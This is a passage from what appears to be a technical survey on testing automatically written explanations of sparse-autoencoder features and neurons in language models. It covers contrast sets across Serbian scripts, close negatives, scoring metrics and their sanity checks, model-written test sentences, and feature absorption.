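In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested automatically written labels of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee". In a passage about coffee shops and funerals, it fired on the letters "coff" in both "coffeeshop" and "coffins". In a passage about a café, it did not fire on the word "coffee", which is a single token rather than "coff" plus an ending. The feature therefore fires on some words that don't refer to coffee and misses some that do. The word "coffin" has most of the spelling of "coffee" without the topic, whereas texts about coffee normally have both.

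The label "coffee" is a better guide to the feature's effect on the output. When the researchers strongly suppressed the feature, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". When they amplified it by a factor of 10, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. The feature seems to promote both "coffin" and "coffee", so the label is at least partly correct.

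Other labels failed similar tests. A feature labeled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on "exposure" in the photographic sense. Another, labeled as responding to the word "Morocco", also fired on "moral".

Ronge and colleagues also used short word lists to separate a word from its context. A feature in layer 18 had the label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee".

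| Text | Does the feature fire? |
|---|---|
| coffee | no |
| cup of coffee | yes |
| cup of poison | yes |
| We drank coffee. | yes |
| We drank poison. | yes |

The feature responds more to "cup of" and "drank" than to the drink itself. Someone could defend the label by arguing that poison in a cup is a drink, but the feature's failure to fire on "coffee" by itself is harder to explain. Other features matched their labels better. One labeled as firing on topics related to coffee fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Another, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on "coffee" even among meaningless strings of letters, and on coffee words in German and Japanese translations.

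Lamsiyah and colleagues also expect a well-supported description to distinguish a feature from similar ones. Layer 18 has five features with "coffee" in their labels, and Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each. The list for drinks included "Merlot" and "Espresso", and the one for cultural significance "Espresso diplomacy" and "Global bean trade". The numbers below are each feature's rescaled total activation on a list.

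| Feature's label | Drinks list | Coffee terms list | Experiences list | Cafés list | Cultural significance list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
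| coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

If the labels distinguished the features, each list would activate its own feature most. That happened for two of the five lists, coffee terms and cafés, compared with an average of one expected from random matching. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels don't distinguish the features.

The lists are a rough test, though, because they differ in more than one property. "Coffee" and "Beans" are common single words, while "Coffeehouse intellectualism" is a rare phrase. The drinks feature may also have scored low because none of the lists contains "cup of" or "drank".

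Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show that labels can fail, and they don't claim the examples are typical. More than 150 features of the model have "coffee" in their labels, and they don't estimate how many of those labels are wrong. Estimating a failure rate would require making the same edit to many texts and testing many features.

### The same Serbian sentence in two scripts

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without losing anything. A researcher can therefore easily change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same.

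*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) converted text in other scripts into Latin letters and found that the features associated with each language were largely different for the converted text. But models seldom see such text in training, so the conversion makes the text less familiar as well as changing its script.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations covering news, educational and travel writing. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Karne added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length to each version, for 300 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them and corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

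Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, and recorded which SAE features fired at the last token of each text. Let F(s) be the set of features that fire there on text s. The Jaccard overlap of two texts is the number of features they share divided by the number that fire on at least one of them:

J(s, s′) = |F(s) ∩ F(s′)| / |F(s) ∪ F(s′)|.

If 22 features fire on each of two texts and 12 of them fire on both, 32 different features fire in total and the overlap is 12/32, or about 0.38. Karne averaged the overlap across all the model's layers.

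| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share little except their meaning, yet their feature overlap is 0.39, three times the 0.13 for unrelated sentences. With 22 features per text, that is about 12 shared features compared with about 5. The paraphrase overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Some of this overlap may come from numbers rather than meaning, because the paraphrases kept numbers such as "1960" unchanged.

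Changing only the script had the smallest effect. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), an earlier study of Serbian in the Gemma models, also found that changing the script altered the active features less than paraphrasing did.

### How often labelled features miss the same meaning

These overlaps describe whole sets of features, so Karne then tested individual labels. A feature and a sentence qualified as a pair if the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and if the feature's label, which Claude Sonnet had written for Neuronpedia, described content. A language model filtered out labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language, which made up about a third of the total.

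A label that describes only content predicts that the feature will respond to a sentence in the same way in any language or script. The miss rate measures how often that prediction fails:

MR(c) = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[i ∉ F(s_c)].

P is the pool of qualifying pairs in one layer, each consisting of a feature i and a sentence s, and the sum runs over every pair. The term in square brackets is 1 if the feature is silent on version c of the sentence and 0 if it fires. At layer 53, for example, the pool held 1,392 pairs, and the feature was silent on the Serbian Cyrillic version in about 480 of them, or 34.6%.

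| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

The average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts is 30.1% at layer 53, about four times the English rate, compared with only 1.4 times at layer 16. The ratio grows partly because the English rate halves between the two layers. Serbian has only about twice as many misses as Russian at layer 53.

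The difference between the scripts also grows with depth. At layer 16 it could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.91 to 1.12. At layer 53 the interval is 1.23 to 1.48. With labels from a second model, Gemini Flash Lite, the ratio at layer 53 was almost the same, 1.36.

A feature in layer 40 labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when it was written in English, Russian or Serbian in Latin script, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Some features failed the other way round. For example, one for "diseases and conditions" fired on every version of a sentence about infectious diseases except the Serbian one in Latin script.

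Most features still responded to the Serbian sentences. The same features were inactive at most 35% of the time on a Serbian version of the matching sentence, compared with 77% to 96% of the time on unrelated sentences.

### Whether a miss contradicts the label

The way features were selected exaggerates the gap between the languages. Every feature in the pool had fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, and the English and Russian tests used rewordings of those versions. A feature that depended partly on an English name or technical term would probably pass the English test, because the paraphrase kept such terms. Serbian had no such advantage, so Karne describes the gaps between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between scripts is more reliable because neither Serbian version was used to select features.

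Many of the sentences also didn't fit the labels. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels were at least partly right about the feature's top-activating examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on an English sentence about negotiations over prisoners' demands. The label explains why the feature didn't fire on the Serbian Cyrillic version, but not why it fired on the English one.

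The miss rate therefore isn't the share of missed activations, but each difference in activation between the two scripts still counts against the label. Suppose a feature fires on the Latin version of a sentence but not on the Cyrillic version. The Cyrillic version is a missed activation if the sentence fits the label, and the Latin version is an unexpected activation if it doesn't. A label that mentions only content is wrong about one of the versions either way, so the test doesn't require deciding whether the sentence fits. Contrast sets have this advantage whenever the edit changes nothing that the explanation mentions.

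This argument assumes that Karne would have seen the feature fire wherever in the sentence it fired, but the study read activations only at the final token. A feature that fires on the word "skier" but is inactive by the final token counts as a miss, even though it detected the skier. The Serbian sentences averaged 45 tokens in Cyrillic and 40 in Latin, while the English ones averaged 26, so a word in the middle of a Serbian sentence tends to be further from the last token. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts, but that check compared whole sets of features and did not use the miss rates. Reading activations at every token would show how many of the misses are real.

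Some misses may also be weak responses, because the SAEs set any activation below a feature's own threshold to zero. In layer 31, the typical active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a drop of about 40% would be enough to reduce it to zero.

Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that the model saw most often in training. English makes up 40% to 45% of the pages in a large public web collection, Russian 6% to 7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbian web text uses Latin script more than Cyrillic. The miss rates averaged over the four layers rise as the text gets rarer, but other differences between the languages could also produce this order. Even within Serbian, the model splits words into tokens differently in the two scripts, though this may itself result from how often the model's developers used each script and how often it appeared in the training data.

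The pattern also appeared in two smaller Gemma models. At the deepest layer tested, the miss rate was 32.6% for Serbian and 10.0% for English in the 12-billion-parameter model, and 53.8% for Serbian and 5.9% for English in the 1-billion-parameter model. Karne repeated the overlap measurements on Llama 3.1 8B but did not repeat the test of labels, so the miss rates may be specific to Gemma and its SAEs.

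Because Karne used the same 300 sentences for every feature, many of the sentences had little to do with the label under test. To test one label closely, a researcher needs texts that almost fit it, and a large collection of texts may already contain some.

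## Searching existing text for near misses

A close negative is a text that closely resembles a component's activating examples but doesn't make the component fire. Unlike the edited texts in a contrast set, it comes from an existing collection. Close negatives are most useful against explanations that are too broad, because such explanations often fit them too.

### How the choice of non-examples decides the result

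In an invented example, a collection of 100,000 texts includes 1,000 legal texts. Of those, 200 contain the word "plaintiff", and an SAE feature fires on exactly those 200. One researcher explains the feature as "legal text" and another as "the word 'plaintiff'". To compare them, a tester takes 50 texts on which the feature fires and 50 on which it doesn't, and checks how often each explanation correctly predicts whether the feature fires.

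| Test texts | "Legal text" fits | "The word 'plaintiff'" fits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 activating texts | 50 | 50 |
| 50 random silent texts | 0 | 0 |
| 50 legal texts without "plaintiff" | 50 | 0 |

Only 800 of the 99,800 silent texts are legal, so a random sample of 50 contains no legal texts in about two tests out of three. Both explanations then get everything right. If the tester instead uses 50 legal texts without the word "plaintiff", the explanation "legal text" wrongly predicts firing on all of them, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The explanation "the word 'plaintiff'" still gets everything right.

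This harder test shows that "legal text" is too broad, but doesn't measure how often that explanation is wrong. The explanation's precision is 50/100, or 0.5, on the test texts and 200/1,000, or 0.2, in the whole collection. It is 0.5 on the test texts because the tester chose equal numbers of activating and silent texts. To estimate the precision in the whole collection, the tester would have to sample at random from all the texts in it that fit the explanation.

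Close negatives also can't reveal unexpected activations, because the component doesn't activate on any of them. If the feature also fired on some recipes, the tester would discover this only by reading more of the texts that activate it.

### Ways to find close negatives

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) judged an explanation by how well it separates activating from non-activating texts. They introduced two scores that later researchers often use. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and several texts, then predicts which texts make the component fire. In fuzzing, the tester marks some tokens in each text, and the model predicts whether the component responds to the marked tokens. Paulo and colleagues noted that the selection of non-activating examples needed refinement, but in 2026 Kim and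 colleagues and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* still drew theirs at random.

In their work on revising and falsifying SAE explanations, Ma and colleagues choose non-examples by their similarity instead. A common way to search by similarity uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. If u is the list for an activating text and v the list for a candidate, their similarity is

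cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The tester ranks the collection by this value and keeps the highest-ranked texts on which the component is silent.

Ma and colleagues report that their close negatives refute automatic explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. Random non-examples are likely to favour broad explanations, since an explainer is barely penalised for writing "legal text" when the correct explanation is "the word 'plaintiff'".

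They also divide each explanation into parts using a structured format, and refine it over repeated rounds with a tree-based method. Separate parts suit a polysemantic component because one part can be wrong while the others are right. A tree search can keep several revisions open at once. For instance, "legal text" might branch into "court documents" and "the word 'plaintiff'". Court documents without that word would then rule out the first revision if the component didn't activate on them. Ma and colleagues found that both the format and the tree-based method improved the explanations.

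Embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so an embedding search may miss texts that resemble the activating examples only in spelling or sentence form. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use the SAE itself to find harder non-examples, taking texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For a feature about coffee, this might produce texts about cafés.

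A third option is to select texts by activation. For each feature, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses 20 activating passages, 10 passages with zero activation and 10 near misses whose highest activation is below the feature's threshold. Such near misses are weaker counterexamples because some of them could count as activating if the threshold were slightly lower.

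### How far scores fall

Delisle and Tan tested how harder non-examples affect scores for 100 randomly chosen features from each of eight language models. One language model wrote the explanations, and another used them to judge how likely each text was to activate the feature. The score, called AUROC or AUC, is the probability that the judge rates a random text that activates the feature above a random one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

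| Model | Random non-examples | Harder non-examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |
| Average of all eight | 0.792 | 0.677 |

The score fell in every model, and on average the judge lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing. When the explainer and the judge swapped roles, the average fell from 0.757 to 0.679. Gemma-2-9B scored highest with random non-examples but lower than Pythia-6.9B with harder ones, though with 100 features per model a difference this small could be due to chance.

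Some of the drop may come from the judge's mistakes. Even with a correct explanation, the judge can face difficult decisions, such as whether a passage about a café counts as being about coffee. Someone would have to read the texts the judge got wrong to find out how many are real counterexamples.

### Does the score react to a worse explanation?

Harder texts help only if the mistakes they reveal change the score. Oikarinen and colleagues studied this by putting the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies into one framework. Each method takes the component's activations on a set of inputs, a, and labels, c, that record whether the explanation fits each input, and computes a score s(a, c). In this framework, the common practice of asking people whether an explanation fits the top-activating examples measures only recall.

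Their two sanity checks start with components whose correct labels are known. The missing-labels check removes each correct label with a 50% probability, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels check doubles the number of labels by adding random wrong ones, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. They rescale every score to between 0 and 1 and count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001. To pass, a score must fall for more than 90% of components in every version of both checks.

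Suppose a component fires on 50 of 1,000 texts and the labels match perfectly, so that all the scores below start at 1. The middle columns show what happens to each score when 25 labels are removed or 50 wrong ones are added. The last two columns give the shares that Oikarinen and colleagues found for real components of vision and language models.

| Score | 25 labels removed | 50 wrong labels added | Real components: score fell after removal | Real components: score fell after addition |
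|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.975 | 0.95 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Recall does not measure wrong labels on silent texts, and precision does not measure missing labels. Accuracy does fall here, but only slightly if the component rarely activates. If the same 50 activating texts were among a million, 50 wrong labels would lower accuracy only to 0.99995, too small a drop to count in the check.

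Five of the 18 scores passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union and AUPRC. Intersection over union is the number of texts that both fit the explanation and activate the component, divided by the number that do at least one. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall across thresholds. AUC failed the extra-labels check because it fell for only 59% of components.

In the legal example, "legal text" has an AUC of 0.996 over all 100,000 texts, because 99,000 of the 99,800 silent texts aren't legal, but its F1 score is only 0.33. F1 would also be close to 1 on a test set of 50 activating texts and 50 random silent ones, so a good metric can't make up for poorly chosen texts. Using close negatives as the silent texts lowers the AUC to 0.5, the same as guessing, so in this case even a poor metric reveals that the explanation is too broad.

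Correlation passed only when the researchers computed it over a uniform sample. When they instead used 25 texts from the most strongly activating 0.2% and 25 chosen at random, it failed the extra-labels check for the same reason as in the earlier "2000 and 2001" example. Its results were then much like those of recall.

Sampling top and random texts also made it harder to recognise correct explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues took components whose function they knew and tested whether each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the correlation score achieved 0.88 with uniform sampling, the best result of any score, and 0.66 with top and random texts.

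Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels check with broader categories instead of random extra inputs, because real explanations rarely err by covering random ones. The results were almost identical.

### When the test set gives away the answer

The way a tester cuts, marks or orders the texts can also produce a high score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. The activating texts were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the ninth token, the middle one. Chen tried a rule that gives "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. The rule does not use the explanation, yet its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating texts) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

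Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. The rule would score 0.880 if the marks on the non-activating texts were placed randomly. The language models showed little sign of using this shortcut. They rarely followed it when it gave the wrong answer, although there were only 16 such cases for each model.

Chen found another shortcut in OpenAI's sets of top and random texts, which list the top-activating texts first. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five texts correlated with the true activations at 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. Chen picked this rule after seeing the data, which gives it some advantage.

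To avoid such shortcuts, a tester should cut and mark close negatives the same way as activating texts, and shuffle the two together. Chen also recommends reporting the best score that a rule can reach without the explanation. As a further control, the tester can give the scorer another component's explanation. In one of Chen's tests on ordinary passages, this reduced a scorer's correlation from 0.331 to 0.013, so that scorer was clearly using the explanations.

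### Four measures for different faults

A single score doesn't show what kind of mistake an explanation makes, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures, called clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness.

For clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the tester compares the component's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts. Let q be the share of pairs, one text from each group, in which the text that fits has the higher activation. Then

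clarity = |2q − 1|,

which is 1 if the activations separate the two groups completely and 0 if they don't separate them at all.

Responsiveness uses the same formula, but only on natural texts. The tester samples texts with high and lower activations, and a language model rates whether each one expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. The tester leaves out the texts rated "partly".

Purity uses the same rated texts but asks whether the highest activations belong to the concept. Let p_j be the share of texts with activations above threshold j that fit the explanation, and r_j the share of fitting texts with activations above that threshold. As the threshold falls and r_j rises,

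purity = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) × p_j.

Puri and colleagues call p_j precision and r_j recall because they treat the component as a detector of the concept, as Gurnee and colleagues do.

Suppose a component is tested on 100 rated texts, 10 of which fit the explanation. It fires most strongly on 10 texts about something else, less strongly on the 10 that fit, and not at all on the other 80. Each fitting text activates the component more than 80 of the 90 others do, so q is 0.89 and responsiveness is 0.78. Purity is only 0.33, because the ten strongest activations are all on texts that don't fit.

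Faithfulness concerns the model's output. The tester multiplies the component's activation by several factors and counts how often the model's continuations express the concept. If R₀ is the share when the activation is zero and R_max the highest share for any factor,

faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀).

If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the component at zero and in 55% at best, faithfulness is 0.45/0.9, or 0.5.

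| Measure | Counterexamples that lower it |
|---|---|
| Clarity | missed activations on newly written texts |
| Responsiveness | missed activations on natural texts, and to a lesser extent unexpected activations |
| Purity | mainly unexpected activations |
| Faithfulness | neither kind, because it measures effects on the output |

Because the first formula takes an absolute value, clarity and responsiveness are also high when the fitting texts consistently have lower activations than the others. Puri and colleagues allow for this because a neuron may represent a concept by a negative activation, but under the strict reading of an explanation these texts would count as missed activations.

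One feature in *FADE* responds to "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Clarity is low, presumably because a language model asked for texts about belts writes about clothing. Responsiveness and purity are high, even though the feature should fail to activate on texts about leather belts, which fit the label. The scores are probably high because *FADE* chooses natural texts by activation rather than similarity, so few texts about leather belts enter the sample. Adding such close negatives would probably lower responsiveness.

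Purity can reveal problems that a score like OpenAI's does not. Puri and colleagues took neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that an earlier project had explained, and picked the 10% with the best scores on a test of predicted activations. These neurons had slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the average neuron in the sample, but lower purity.

Purity scores depend heavily on the sample. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes 67% of the variation in purity scores for Pythia-160M, and 62% for Apertus-8B, to the random draw of examples. One purity measurement of a component is therefore weak evidence unless the tester repeats it with new texts.

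### Is the wording to blame?

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that when a component is scored through a written explanation, a low score may come from the explainer's prompt, the examples it received or the format of its answer, even if the component has a clear meaning. They also consider a component interpretable if people can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, even if it has no short description.

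Paulo and Belrose's main alternative is a test called intruder detection. A person or language model reads four texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tries to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They did the task themselves for 105 features and were right 64% of the time on average. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely agreed with them about which features were easy, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

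The objection is a good reason not to conclude from a low score that a component is uninterpretable, but it matters less when the explanation itself is being tested. If "legal text" describes a passage that doesn't activate the feature, the explanation is wrong about that passage, whether the explainer made a mistake or the feature is messy.

The effect of wording alone also depends on the score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* paraphrased explanations and measured the fraction of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that paraphrasing made no difference. The values for detection were 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models, but those for fuzzing were only 0.24 and 0.27. Drawing different activating examples changed detection scores far more than paraphrasing did, with values of 0.18 and 0.07. A tester who uses detection therefore has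 more reason to worry about the choice of examples than about the exact phrasing.

Intruder detection doesn't solve the problem of easy non-examples either. Its intruders are texts that activate other features, and they don't have to resemble the four activating texts. For the "plaintiff" feature, a recipe among four court reports would be easy to spot whether the feature responded to the word or to legal text in general. A court report without the word would be harder to spot, and a reader who still found it would have noticed what the feature responds to.

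## Test sentences written by language models

A collection of existing texts may not contain the case a tester wants to try. Someone who suspects that a neuron labelled "days of the week" doesn't respond to Thursdays can ask a language model for twenty sentences about Thursdays, run them through the model under study and measure the neuron's activations.

Test sentences written by a language model work better for finding missed activations than unexpected ones. To look for missed activations, the language model only has to write sentences that fit the explanation. An unexpected activation could occur on any other text, so the language model has to guess what else might make the component fire.

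### GPT-4 revises its own explanations

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to the explanations it had written for GPT-2's neurons. They measured each neuron's activations on these counterexamples, and GPT-4 then revised the explanation. OpenAI reports that this raised the scores. Most explanations in the dataset had scored poorly, so they had plenty of room to improve.

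A revised explanation can score higher and still have counterexamples. Scoring an explanation on top-activating and random texts rarely reveals that it is too broad, as the "2000 and 2001" example showed. OpenAI also warns that a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes only a correlation, not the mechanism that makes the neuron fire.

Another method from 2023, called SASC, calculates a score from the written sentences themselves. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how it works. As with the clarity measure in *FADE*, a language model writes texts that fit the explanation, but the score uses average activations:

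score = (mean activation on fitting texts − mean activation on unrelated texts) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the component's activation. The developers of SASC first tried it on artificial components that they had built to respond to a known phrase, so they could check the answers. The method found the right explanation for 88% of them, and for about 67% when the developers restricted the text collection or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are flattering, because the texts came from the same dataset as the phrases.

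An average can also hide many missed activations. If σ is 1 and a component has an activation of 6 on half of the fitting texts and 0 on everything else, its score is 3. That looks excellent, even though the explanation is wrong about half of the fitting texts. To find out how often an explanation fails, a tester has to count the texts it gets wrong.

### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

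Huang and colleagues tested neuron explanations from OpenAI's dataset. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each.

In the search for missed activations, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. The search for unexpected activations used a large text collection, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each word or phrase on which the neuron fired fit the explanation. Searching real text avoids having to guess what else might activate the neuron.

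The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid. Most mistakes concerned explanations about spelling, because GPT-3.5 receives tokens and has no direct access to their letters. A short program could check those cases instead. The researchers also removed sentences for which the explanation was too vague to give a clear prediction.

The neurons in these examples each failed in both ways.

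| Explanation | Fired as predicted | Missed activation | Unexpected activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| color-related words | a sky in shades of violet and pink | a garden in shades of magenta | a woman opening a bakery |
| years, specifically four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | revamping a website |
| reflexive pronouns related to people or entities | themselves | herself | twisting a doorknob |

On these sentences, the explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score of 0.56. They still contained information, since explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0.00.

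The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's original scores, so a researcher could not have used the original scores to pick out the better explanations among these 300. The original scores may still be useful over a wider range, because all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation tends to be weak when one measure varies so little.

The low recall also depends on the threshold, which Huang and colleagues set at zero. As with the Arabic-script feature, a higher threshold would probably raise recall but lower precision.

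### Whether the explained neurons affect the output

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons pass on the information named in their explanations. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model answers "2024". The researchers ran the prompt again but replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron passes the year in the prompt on to the rest of the model, the answer should change to "2001".

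They found no task on which changing a single neuron had this kind of effect, so they also changed groups of neurons with similar explanations. The groups concerned numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and the tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming the capital of a country. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons with explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen because their activations closely followed the relevant words in the test sentences.

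These results count against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit, since choosing neurons at random would have worked about as well on most tasks. They are not counterexamples to a claim about when a neuron fires, because a neuron could fire on every mention of a year and on nothing else while the model uses hundreds of other neurons to work out the answer.

### When the explanation is at fault and when the feature is

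If a neuron doesn't fire on a sentence that fits its explanation, the explanation is wrong about that sentence. The same result is harder to interpret for an SAE feature, because the feature is only a learned approximation of something in the model. The explanation may describe the wrong concept, or the feature may be an unreliable detector of the right one.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of descriptions that named the wrong concept. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from this description did not activate it at all. The feature responded to the programming language Dart, and texts written from an explanation that named Dart and some of its typical code activated it strongly. Another feature had the description "third-person singular verbs". Texts written from that description also failed to activate the feature, which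 responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Tian and colleagues wanted to measure the reliability of the feature itself, so they left the explanation out. They collected 15 short passages that activate a feature, ten of them from its strongest activations, and marked the activating tokens. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same traits. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. This measure corresponds to precision, with the example passages in place of the explanation. In early trials, the researchers also included automatically generated descriptions in the instructions, but the new texts activated the features less often. They think some of the descriptions were too general.

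They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they tested, 1,347 had explanations with high scores, and 82 of these (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts. Most features with good explanations were therefore quite reliable, but a high score didn't guarantee reliability. Across all 2,061 features in the analysis, the correlation between explanation score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

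Ten texts give a rough estimate for a single feature, but chance can't explain all 82 cases. If every feature fired on 90% of similar texts, the probability that a feature would fire on five or fewer out of ten would be about 0.0016, so about two of the 1,347 features would do so. This calculation treats the ten texts as independent, which is not quite true because the language model wrote them together.

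### Did the new texts really resemble the old ones?

A feature could also score low on sensitivity because the language model wrote unsuitable texts. Tian and colleagues checked this with human annotators, who saw several activating passages and one further text without knowing where it came from. The check covered only features with high explanation scores.

| Source of the further text | Number | Annotators' ratings |
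|---|---|---|
| Newly written, did not activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the activating passages |
| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Annotators rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated". With just 24 real texts for comparison, the difference between 79% and 83% could easily be 15 points larger or smaller, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even without the fifth of failed texts that weren't rated "indistinguishable", a feature that fired on five of its ten texts would have failed to fire on about four of the remaining nine.

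Some of the new texts also begin too abruptly. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, and in about 30% of the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before the one that should have activated the feature. These texts failed to activate their feature more often than the others, although most did activate it. Eight features with high explanation scores fired on none of their new texts, and Tian and colleagues think abrupt beginnings may be the reason for three of them.

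The result also covers only a minority of features, about a fifth of the 10,000 sampled from the large SAE. The researchers excluded rare features, those with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens. They also kept a feature only if at least 90% of its passages still activated it when cut to ten tokens on either side of the activating one. This prevents them from mistaking the effect of a short text for poor sensitivity, but it favours features that don't need much context.

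### Wider SAEs have less reliable features

Researchers make SAEs wider, by adding features, in the hope of finding more specific concepts. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as width increases, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline persisted when they adjusted for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they compared. Among SAEs of the same width, sensitivity was higher in those that allow more features to be active at once.

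The filter removed 51% of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million, so the comparison covers only the features that passed. The researchers found the same trends with other cut-offs for the shortened passages, but they did not test the features that were too rare.

### How a specific feature can silence a general one

Absorption is one reason a feature misses texts that fit its explanation. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered it in features for the first letter of a word. In Gemma 2 2B, one SAE feature fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short". Another feature, for "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires there instead.

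The cause is the penalty that pushes most activations to zero during training. In a simplified example, suppose u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, where u represents beginning with S and v represents the word "short". The model's internal state is u for "sun" and u + v for "short". An SAE with two features can rebuild both states exactly in two ways.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
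|---|---|---|
| Direction of the first feature | u | u |
| Direction of the second feature | v | (u + v)/√2 |
| Activations on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Sum of activations on "short" | 2 | about 1.41 |

If the penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations, absorption lowers it, so training favours absorption. The first feature then fires on every word that begins with S, such as "sun", except "short".

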